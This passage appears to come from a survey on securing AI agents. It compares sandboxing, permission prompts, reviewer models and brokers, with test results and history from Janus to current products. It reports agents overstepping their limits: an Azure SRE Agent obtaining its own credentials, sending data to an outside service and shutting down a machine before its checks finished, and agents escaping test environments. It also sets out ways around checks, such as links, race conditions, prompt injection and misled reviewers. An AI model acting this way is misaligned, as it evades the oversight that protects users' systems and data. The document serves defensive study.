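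The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it mostly measures the isolation half of the design. In a separate test where the supervisor handled every message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The increase is still negligible next to a language model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether the rules held, and all ten passed. The checks used ordinary allowed and forbidden actions, so they don't show how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker.

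### Rules and people as deciders

Sandlock can enforce a decision, but the decision has to come from a fixed rule, a person or a second model. Fixed rules produce the same decision no matter how tired the user is or how persuasive the agent is. But somebody has to commit to them in advance, and Yan's experiment suggests that many people won't.

Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

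The group that decided everything blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, the group with the model blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. The experiment provides little evidence about how well firm rules work, because participants wrote so few of them. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The result for the group with the model is perhaps more worrying for mediation, because the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approval wasn't always careless.

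Developers approve even more. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the share at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so neither figure proves that users were careless. The sandbox that cut prompts by 84% left users with fewer decisions, but that reduction doesn't show how well they made the rest.

A later experiment tested how closely people read approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own code was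 at risk in the test environment. Developers might take more care with a production system. Even so, the decline during the session is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts when there are too many of them.

The approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that sending more actions for review can make the outcome less safe. The paper did not observe real reviewers,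 but its result fits what happened to Anthropic's testers.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most approvals to another model. Claude Code's auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It applies ordinary permission rules first. Tools that only read or search and edits inside the project pass without review, while shell commands, web fetches and most other actions go to a classifier, which judges whether the user authorised them. Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, but its sandbox comes first. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox.

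| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' output |
| Harmless or user-approved actions let through | 99.6%, from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 99.1%, from a sample of real requests at OpenAI |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
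| Attacks caught | 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

These are the makers' own figures, and the test sets differ too much to rank the two products. Anthropic's 83% is based on only 52 cases, so a standard statistical estimate puts the true catch rate for such cases anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out anything that nobody noticed.

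The 83% also reflects a choice to block fewer harmless actions. Auto mode's classifier runs a fast check, then a slower one that reasons about whatever the first flagged. On its own, the fast check missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the request didn't clearly authorise.

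Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewer should read. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and withholds tool output so that an injected instruction can't reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer gets tool output and can look things up. This helps when a command's safety depends on facts the user never mentioned, but it also gives an attacker a way to get instructions to the reviewer.

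Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported OpenAI's early results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. With auto-review, Codex stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The sandbox therefore prevented most of the possible interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the feature does not guarantee security.

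*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 prompts that left it unclear what the user had authorised. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them were file edits that never reached the classifier. This is a weakness because an agent that can't run a dangerous command can sometimes get the same result by editing a file. Because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous, the results don't give a failure rate for everyday use.

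*Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's own message contained the instruction for it. A reviewer that checks for the user's consent should usually behave this way, but it offers little protection when someone has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic has since described hard denials, which are actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier is meant to refuse even when the user asks for them.

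Mediation is supposed to help when an agent misuses access it was given, but both reviewers also leave some of that misuse unchecked. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions that the sandbox already permits, and auto mode's classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. If an agent ruined the developer's code with ordinary edits, neither product would review those edits before they happened.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

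The main objection to mediation is that an agent may be able to alter or bypass the check. If the rules are in a file that the agent can edit, a hijacked agent can change them. If the check covers only one tool, the agent can use another, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another path when denied permission, so even an honest attempt to finish the task can look much like an attack on the check.

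Supporters of mediation reply that the check belongs outside the agent's environment, where Sandlock's supervisor runs, as does a broker on another machine. The harness can also protect its own settings. A repository can't use project settings to put Claude Code into auto mode or turn off its permission checks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, and auto mode's default rules call for the classifier to block changes to the agent's permission settings.

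This answers the objection about tampering, but the check can fail in other ways. A model that reviews requests from another machine can still misjudge one. Even if it judges each action accurately, a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user never wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the bug fix, reading the configuration file and pushing a branch could each be permitted. Only a check that keeps a record of the first step, or inspects what the second one sends, could detect that the password was being sent out.

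### Evidence that would settle the question

Counting denials can't show that request-level rules reduce harm. Anthropic cites its customer Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode has a real effect. But some of the denied actions may have been harmless, and in other cases the agent may have done the same damage another way. Convincing evidence would come from running the same model on the same tasks with the same access, with and without the check, and counting both harmful effects and finished tasks.

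*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tried something close to this. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents with neutral instructions and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. All of the study's comparisons were inconclusive by its preset criteria. Because such harm is rare, a study would need nearly 200 runs with the gate and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4 in 60 to 1 in 100, by the usual sample-size formula.

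Attack tests produce more failures to count, but the effect of the check has to be separated from the effects of the model and the sandbox. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the models accounted for nearly all of the resistance. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with auto-review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so this large drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI has released a newer version of auto-review since the test.

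Anthropic has also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to the outcome that matters, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, perhaps partly based on the work they were doing. Assigning modes at random would remove that problem. Every group would also need the same sandbox. Requests to cross its boundary would go to a person in one group and to a reviewer model in another, and would be refused automatically in a third. The third group would show how much harm the sandbox prevents on its own, and how much work the agent can't finish when no requests are approved.

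## The case for an isolated environment with one checked exit

In Codex, the sandbox contains ordinary commands, and the reviewer sees only the requests that need more access. A third position makes a principle of this arrangement: isolate the agent, leave one way out, and check everything that uses it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A check controls only the requests that reach it.
2. An agent that can run code will sometimes find a way around a check, unless its environment offers none.
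3. To be useful, an agent's work has to leave the environment.
4. Some of what leaves by a permitted route is harmful, and a fixed list of resources can't tell it from the rest.

Isolation closes the routes agents could use to get around mediation's checks, while mediation checks what leaves by the permitted route, which could otherwise let harm through.

### Testing the premises

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) show how a single unchecked route can defeat an otherwise perfect check. In their system, the agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call that it respects an agreed contract, and a gate runs the call only if the proof is valid. If the contract sets a budget of €2,000 and the gate's ledger shows €900 spent, an agent that can also pay a merchant directly could spend another €1,500 without going through the gate. The ledger would still show €900,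 so the gate would accept a further booking of €1,000, bringing the total to €3,400. Accounting for direct payments in the gate's checks doesn't help, because the checks would then have to treat overspending as possible during any call, so no proof would succeed and the agent could do nothing.

An unchecked route matters only if it leads to something the contract protects, so the agent can still write temporary files freely. A designer can sometimes put a gate in front of the service instead of enclosing the agent, as *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did to protect a calendar. But a developer can't put a gate in front of every site a shell can reach, so for a general-purpose agent it is easier to close the routes at the agent's end.

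Experiments and incident reports support the claim that agents sometimes use such routes. In Li and colleagues' tests, the shell was one. NVIDIA (2026) cites recent reports from several AI laboratories whose agents broke out of test environments and reached systems they should never have had access to. Neither source gives a rate for ordinary work.

Work has to leave the environment even in Docker's clone mode, but there a developer checks it once, by reviewing the branch at the end. That review is enough for the bug fix, and automatically checking every outgoing request would add little. An agent that repairs live services, however, has no final stage at which a developer could review its work.

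The upload of a Cowork user's files through Anthropic's own API is good evidence that a permitted route can be used to cause harm. A check at the exit helps only if it can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, as Anthropic's later proxy could by checking the session token.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in services on the company's cloud. It works on production systems, so its designers can't exclude them from its environment. Microsoft has described four incidents that led it to change the agent's design, none of which involved an attacker.

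In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out how to log in again, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. In another case, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free online text-recognition service. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have contained customer data.

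The agent also found a password or key in a customer's repository, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it. In the last incident, the agent was supposed to shut down a virtual machine only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down.

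| Incident | What isolation does about it | What mediation does about it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-issued token | Puts the harness and its login code out of reach | A proxy supplies credentials only for approved requests | Microsoft considers this failure closed |
| Image sent outside | Blocks connections to unapproved hosts | Decides which hosts to approve | Data can still go to an approved host |
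| Remembered secret | Nothing, because the secret was in material the agent had to read | A filter removes recognised secrets from tool output | The filter is an internal pilot, and can miss secrets |
| Machine wrongly shut down | Nothing, because the agent needed this access | A person approves every change | Sorting safe changes from dangerous ones |

Microsoft's first design ran the harness, its credentials, the tools and any code the model wrote on one machine, as coding assistants do. A hook in the harness could inspect a command before it ran, but the agent could also inspect, change or stop the hook. Microsoft therefore moved the tools and the model's code into a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow interface connects the microVM to a trusted runtime, which handles the model's reasoning and the order of its steps. The agent can install packages and start any process inside the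 microVM, but the policy and the credential machinery are kept outside it. Tools get stand-in values that a proxy exchanges for real credentials, and outgoing connections fail unless the policy permits them.

Moving Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine slightly weakened security, whereas Microsoft moved its harness out to improve security. The location of credentials and policy enforcement helps explain the difference. Before the move, Microsoft's harness fetched credentials and enforced policy on the same machine that ran the agent's code. Anthropic kept Cowork's credentials on the host both before and after its change.

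In production, the agent can currently read freely, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft calls this safe but admits that it requires the same approval to restart a spare test machine as a critical one. Microsoft also argues that an agent that needs approval for every meaningful action leaves a person running the system one click at a time, and by that standard the product's isolation is much more developed than its autonomy.

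Microsoft is building a guard, separate from the agent's reasoning, to score each proposed change by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. In the shutdown incident, two of the five checks had no result, so a guard that required current evidence would have sent the decision to a person. Microsoft describes the guard as the least settled part of the design. It also says the guard already lets the agent take low-risk actions in runs that start without anyone present, which seems to conflict with the rule that every change needs approval.

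A whole team shares one agent, which creates another confused deputy problem. A user with few permissions could store something in the shared memory that later influences an administrator's session. Microsoft's solution is to let the requester's role determine which tools, memory and resources the environment contains. The agent can't add to them. In the earlier notation, each requester gets a different R.

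Two of the gaps Microsoft says it recently closed are relevant to this argument. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through another channel that bypassed the hooks. The shutdown had also taken a path that the approval policy didn't cover, so even a team that set out to check every production change had missed some routes. In the other gap, after Microsoft had approved a connected MCP server, the server could quietly expand what it did. Microsoft gives no incident counts from before and after the redesign, so its account explains the reasons for the architecture but doesn't measure the benefit.

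### A request's path through OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source program that runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex in an isolated environment with one checked exit. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. Users deal only with the gateway, which takes their policies and credentials and creates agents. Each agent has its own supervisor, which decides whether to allow the agent's outgoing requests. The agent runs in a sandbox with a small process called the broker, and a network fence surrounds the sandbox.

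The name "broker" is a little misleading here, because it usually means a trusted process outside the agent's environment that carries out approved requests. In OpenShell the supervisor does this, and the broker only forwards requests from inside the sandbox.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent is ready to push its branch:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the gateway a policy and a git credential. The gateway starts a supervisor, and a component called the compute driver places the supervisor and the sandbox in separate containers or machines.
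2. The agent runs git, which asks the kernel for a network connection. A seccomp filter traps the call, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor compares the destination with the policy. For web traffic that the developer has configured it to read, it can also allow reads from a service and refuse writes to it, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*.
4. If the policy allows the push, the supervisor inserts the real credential, opens the connection itself and relays the data.

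A hostile program in the sandbox might avoid the broker, but its only way out would still be the channel to the supervisor, which does the mediating. The outer fence isolates the program by blocking every other network path.

File access is mostly controlled through isolation. The broker applies a Landlock ruleset, and NVIDIA's platform fixes the file rules when it creates the sandbox, though an operator can change the network rules during the run. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that the agent can also ask the supervisor for more network access. This is convenient when the agent finds mid-run that it needs another package, but it also lets the agent argue for wider permissions. NVIDIA therefore supplies a policy prover, a program that uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within limits set by the operator.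 If the policy doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. NVIDIA has since moved the supervisor outside the sandbox, much as Microsoft did with its harness. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs.

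### Kairos and held effects

A check at the exit normally has to allow or refuse a request when it arrives, before anyone can see the consequences. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outside guide while setting up a repository and adds a git hook that the guide recommends. The hook will try to send the developer's private key to a stranger, but hooks are common, so refusing them all would block ordinary work.

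The prototype, Kairos, lets the agent keep working while keeping the hook out of the real repository. The agent works in a microVM on a copy of the project that contains the hook. When the agent commits, the hook runs in the microVM and tries to send the key. The policy blocks the request, and a reviewer uses the attempt as evidence to discard the hook.

For each effect *e*, such as a file write or a web request, Kairos computes

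δ(σ, *e*) ∈ {release, refuse, defer},

where σ is the record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far. "Defer" differs from "ask" in the earlier definition of mediation because the agent usually keeps working while the effect waits.

The policy first blocks any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It then requires each value that steers the effect, such as a recipient or a destination, to match a value from a trusted source, such as the user's task. It also requires any sensitive data in the effect to be cleared for its destination. Kairos releases effects that pass both tests and defers the rest to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person or a model. The oracle can't release blocked effects.

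The design gives three guarantees, whatever the agent does:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused.

The guarantees assume that the agent has no other channel to the outside, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model provider isn't helping the attacker. They don't cover escapes from the microVM, covert channels or attacks that merely stop the system from working. They also don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. For that, Hempel and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't disguise data, because the monitor identifies a value by matching its text. Ordinary software can prevent a match too. Git compresses the commits it pushes, so the monitor might miss a password inside one.

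How long Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the agent needs back. Kairos keeps file writes and deletions in a separate layer, which it later applies or discards. A proxy can hold a web request that changes something while the agent receives a stand-in reply. A request for information can't be held this way because the agent needs the real answer, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Kairos doesn't hold the agent's written replies to the user or its traffic to the model provider.

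Kairos also can't undo anything it has released to an outside party. It can't erase a discarded step from the model's context either, so it sends the agent a notice that the effect never happened. These limits matter more for Azure SRE Agent than for the bug fix, because an agent that restarts a server must check whether the server came back, and a stand-in reply doesn't show that.

Hempel and colleagues tested the policy and oracle on three benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo simulates applications such as banking and email, AgentDyn uses more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo's attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

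| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeed, without and with Kairos | Tasks finished when nobody attacks | Tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% | 59.8% and 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% | 55.5% and 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% | Not reported |

On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused every deferred effect was about as secure but finished only 42.7% of tasks when nobody attacked. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's task into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, finished 38.0% and let only 0.2% of attacks succeed. Deferring effects instead of refusing them therefore let the agent finish many more tasks with little loss of security. In attack-free runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, which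 kept extra language-model token use to 17.7%.

On AgentDyn, tasks under attack kept 90% of their usual success when they continued past one held effect, but 62% when they continued past two or more, because later steps often depended on something that hadn't happened yet. On AutoDojo, the attacks that still succeeded were those where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own, much as Anthropic's classifier sometimes misclassified a loose remark as consent.

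These figures come from simulated tools, not from the microVM. An adapter passed each tool call to the monitor, and the test policy specified which part of the call named the destination. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests, and would have to infer more. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, on models that were no longer current. They did measure delay at the real boundary, where Kairos added about 1.9 ms to a file operation and 1.2 ms to a web request.

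### One exit as a target

Putting every decision in one place also gives attackers an obvious target. OpenShell's supervisor handles the credentials and opens the connections, so an attacker who took it over would gain all the access the agent was supposed to lack. The supervisor also has to process whatever a hostile agent sends it. The gateway is a more valuable target because it can manage many sandboxes. Yet gateways could start without authentication until version 0.1.6, in late October 2026, according to the Agent Security Index's directory entry *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

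Supporters can reply that if the exit is removed, the authority it held still exists somewhere else. In Microsoft's first design, the credentials and the policy were on the agent's own machine, where a hijacked agent could reach them without breaking into anything. A separate exit runs none of the agent's code, and defenders can concentrate on securing it.

A designer can also limit the damage when part of the exit fails. In NVIDIA's tests of OpenShell, challenger agents spent ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions trying to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result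 is encouraging, but it comes from only nine hours of testing by OpenShell's maker. The proposal was also malformed, so OpenShell may have rejected it for its form rather than for the access it granted.

NVIDIA has added a second guard called Sentry in case the first one fails. Sentry monitors agents from a separate processor that they can't reach in NVIDIA's servers, and NVIDIA says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. The company told Reuters that the whole platform could have prevented the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* repeats the claim but mentions no test of it. Airlock also addresses the risk that the first guard fails, by rebuilding OpenShell on two virtual machines that the hardware protects from each other and from the host.

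The reply is weakest on Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Hempel and colleagues assume that their monitor meets it, but the prototype relies on a general-purpose web proxy, several layers of file-system software and a trusted host. An exit built this way may well be safer than credentials spread across the agent's environment, but it is not a verified reference monitor.

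### A test of the three positions

Researchers could compare the positions by giving the same agent the same tasks and attacks in four set-ups: an ordinary machine without checks, the same machine with checks, an isolated environment with a fixed set of permitted destinations, and an isolated environment with one checked exit. They would need to record the agent's effects independently of the checks, because a check's log omits any action that bypasses the check. Some tasks should produce output that a person can review at the end, and others should change live services.

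If checks alone are enough, the ordinary machine with checks should do about as well as the isolated environment with one checked exit. If isolation alone is enough, so should the isolated environment with permitted destinations. If both are needed, harm should get through by unchecked routes on the ordinary machine and by permitted routes in the environment with permitted destinations. The checked exit should reduce both while still letting the agent finish its work.

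The Kairos experiments can't settle this, because every simulated tool call went through the adapter and the agent had no other route. Hempel and colleagues call for a benchmark in which actions have real effects on a system. They also note that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, which is where a monitor that tracks the whole run should help most.

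## Files and processes: whether a check sees what will take effect

In the bug fix, a developer can write a rule that denies the agent access to the repository's password file. The rule identifies the file by its path, but the same file can be reached under several names. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects any program that opens it to another path. A hard link is a second, equal name for the same file. On a Mac, changing the capitalization of the path usually works too, because the default file system ignores case. If the check only compares the requested path with the one in the rule, the agent can read the password file under any of these other names.

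Rules about commands have the same weakness, since a program's name doesn't show what the program will do. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many published exploits against coding agents share one cause: a check approves a name, and a later step turns that name into a different object, such as another file or an unexpected action.

Isolation avoids the problem when the designer leaves the object out of the environment, because no name leads to it. Supporters of mediation reply that a well-built check can examine the object instead of the name. Researchers worked on that problem for years before language models could run commands.

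### From Janus to Ostia

In the 1990s, web browsers passed downloaded documents and films to helper programs, which ran with the user's full authority. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) described Janus, a tool for confining such programs. Janus runs as a separate process and uses the operating system's debugging facility to pause the helper whenever it makes a sensitive system call. It checks the call's arguments against the rules in a configuration file, then lets the call proceed or makes it fail. Calls that no rule allows fail by default. When the helper starts another program, Janus starts a copy of itself to watch the new program under the same rules.

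Janus let ordinary users confine existing programs without changing the programs or the kernel. It needed only about 2,100 lines of code, while one of the document viewers it confined had more than 60,000. It was also fast, because it checked a file when the confined program opened it rather than at every read or write. But Janus still based its file checks on the path in the call, and Goldberg and colleagues had run only simple checks of its security.

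*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) described what had gone wrong in Janus, which had by then been rewritten several times. Janus kept its own record of the type of each network connection, and a program could make that record wrong by rearranging its connections. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and nobody noticed the mistake for several years. Programs could also reach files by routes that Janus didn't watch, such as receiving an already opened file from another process. Refusing a system call could also be dangerous, because some programs that fail to give up a privilege keep running with it.

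The hardest problem was the short delay between Janus checking a path and the kernel opening the file. During that delay, a second process in the sandbox could change a link so that the approved path led to a forbidden file. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which concurrent steps happen. Tools often tried to prevent it by following all the links first and checking the final path, but another process could change that path too. Garfinkel considered three sets of restrictions on links, and each left a way around the check. A more promising solution was to have a trusted process open the file instead of the sandboxed one.

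Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) built the Ostia sandbox on that idea. The confined program can't open files or network connections itself. A library inside the program turns each attempt into a message to a trusted process outside, which checks the policy, opens the file and hands the open file back. The program then reads and writes it directly. Because the same process checks and opens the file, it can do both without interference from other processes. The kernel only has to refuse direct attempts, which took about 200 lines of code. Garfinkel and colleagues call the trusted process an "agent", but the current term is "broker".

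Filtering remained common in research and in commercial anti-virus software. In 2007, Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* that attackers could reliably exploit its timing problem. A wrapper is a check that runs inside the kernel just before a system call. The wrapper and the kernel copy some of the call's arguments separately, and another thread of the program can change those arguments between the two copies. This makes wrappers vulnerable even though they seem to satisfy Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

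Sixteen of the 23 wrappers supplied with one toolkit had at least one such flaw, and Watson reports that every race he tried to exploit succeeded. Some of the attacks also made the log record a different command from the one that ran. He concluded that tools of this kind needed a new architecture rather than more patches. Sandlock applies this lesson by leaving path rules to the kernel and never approving a path that the kernel will read again.

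### The same gap in coding agents

An agent worsens the old problem of checks that don't see what will take effect, because it can create misleading names itself and then ask a trusted program to act on them. Commey finds this problem in five places.

| What the check examines | What takes effect | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A path | The file the kernel opens | Links, alternative spellings, or a folder swapped after the check |
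| A command and its arguments | What the program does with them | Options that write files, or programs that run any code they receive |
| A git command in a folder | Code that the repository's settings tell git to run | Settings written by an attacker or by the agent |
| A file written to the workspace | A program that another tool later runs | Tools that recognise a file by its content or by an unexpected spelling |
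| The text of an approval request | The request that runs after approval | Changed arguments, a redirected link or newly added content |

Commercial products have had such flaws. In one case disclosed in 2026, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was a link to a file in the user's home folder. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong. In another case, a list of commands that were supposed to be harmless and read-only included some with options that could write files or run code.

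Anthropic describes a related problem from its work on Cowork, where a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. A program therefore has to follow links before it checks whether a path is allowed. Garfinkel's experience suggests that following links first is not enough if another process can change the path after the check but before the file is opened.

### A cell and a broker

Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a prototype Commey published in October 2026, applies Ostia's approach to an entire coding agent. It runs on macOS and is designed for the case where an attacker already controls everything in the agent's environment, including the model and the harness.

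The environment, which Commey calls a cell, is a kernel sandbox. The agent can load its own software, read a key for signing requests and connect to one broker. It can't open the files in its workspace, make network connections or start programs. Even its messages to the model provider go through the broker. The agent can still learn whether a file exists and how large it is.

Suppose a hostile repository contains a harmless-looking link to the password file, and the bug-fixing agent asks to read it. The broker handles the request in six stages:

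1. **Authenticate.** It checks the signature, makes sure that the request is recent and not a repeat, and confirms that the operator has given this agent the file-reading tool.
2. **Resolve.** It follows the link to the password file, then notes the file's real path and its inode number, which identifies the file itself regardless of its name.
3. **Decide.** It compares the real path with the policy, which requires approval for reading likely credentials.
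4. **Gate.** It holds the request and tells the reviewer that the agent wants to read the password file, whatever name the agent used.
5. **Execute.** If the reviewer approves, it walks to the file one folder at a time, refuses any link it meets on the way, and checks that the inode number still matches.
6. **Record.** It adds the result to a signed log, in which each entry depends on the one before, so later changes are detectable.

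The broker also writes a log entry before the operation starts. If that entry fails, it doesn't run the operation.

Hard links need a separate rule. The broker can't determine a file's other names, so it asks for approval to read any file that has more than one. The exception is a file that the agent wrote through the broker and that hasn't changed since, because reading it back discloses nothing new.

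The default policy has 26 path rules. Most require approval to read or write likely credentials, or to write files that other tools might run. The policy also forbids direct writes to git's own records. The agent can use any other workspace file freely through the broker, so the policy doesn't protect sensitive files that its author didn't think to list.

### Approvals that can't be reused

An approval is also a check, and the agent may be able to change what the request refers to after the reviewer approves it. In an early version of the prototype, the agent could ask to read a test certificate through a link, then redirect the link to the password file once the reviewer had agreed. The broker still accepted the approval because the text of the request hadn't changed.

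In the finished prototype, each approval applies to one agent, one tool, one exact set of arguments and one resolved object. It expires after ten minutes and works only once. When the agent presents it, the broker resolves the request again and refuses if anything has changed. For a git commit, the approval also covers the current branch and the staged content. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a spelling fix and then add a backdoor before committing.

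This protection is incomplete for some other git operations. For example, an approved merge may refer to another branch, and the broker doesn't check whether that branch has changed since the review.

### One policy for the broker and its programs

When the agent asks to run the tests, the broker starts the test program but doesn't examine each file the program opens. A script could therefore read a file that the agent would need approval to read. To prevent this, the broker translates its path rules into a profile for Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, and starts the program under that profile.

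The translated rules are slightly stricter than the broker's own. A running program cannot request approval, so the profile denies everything that the broker would hold for review. The profile also blocks the network and prevents a program from renaming a protected file. Commey compared the broker with the profile on 52 combinations of path and access. All the results were as expected, including three deliberate differences.

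Seatbelt still matches names, so a hard link could bypass the profile. The broker therefore refuses to start any program while the workspace contains a file with more than one name. This also blocks programs in harmless projects, such as a repository cloned from another folder on the same disk.

### What the evaluation found

Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks and compared it with simpler designs. He judged each attack by its effects, such as changed files or secrets in a server's log, not by what the broker reported. He also ran 46 ordinary operations and 7 longer workflows, with a simulated reviewer that approved every request.

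| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Ordinary operations finished | Workflows finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to all tools | 74 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 of 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Broker without the cell's sandbox | 12 of 74 | 13 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Complete prototype | 2 of 74 | 14 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

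Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address. The suite also included reconstructions of ten publicly disclosed incidents. All ten succeeded against the allowlist, and six still succeeded with a command sandbox added. The complete prototype blocked seven and held three for review.

The 14 held attacks count as contained only because nobody approved them. If a reviewer approved everything, as many as 16 attacks could succeed, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. Commey's reviewers would see more accurate requests, which should help, but he didn't test how well people judge them. The 46 ordinary operations produced 8 approval prompts.

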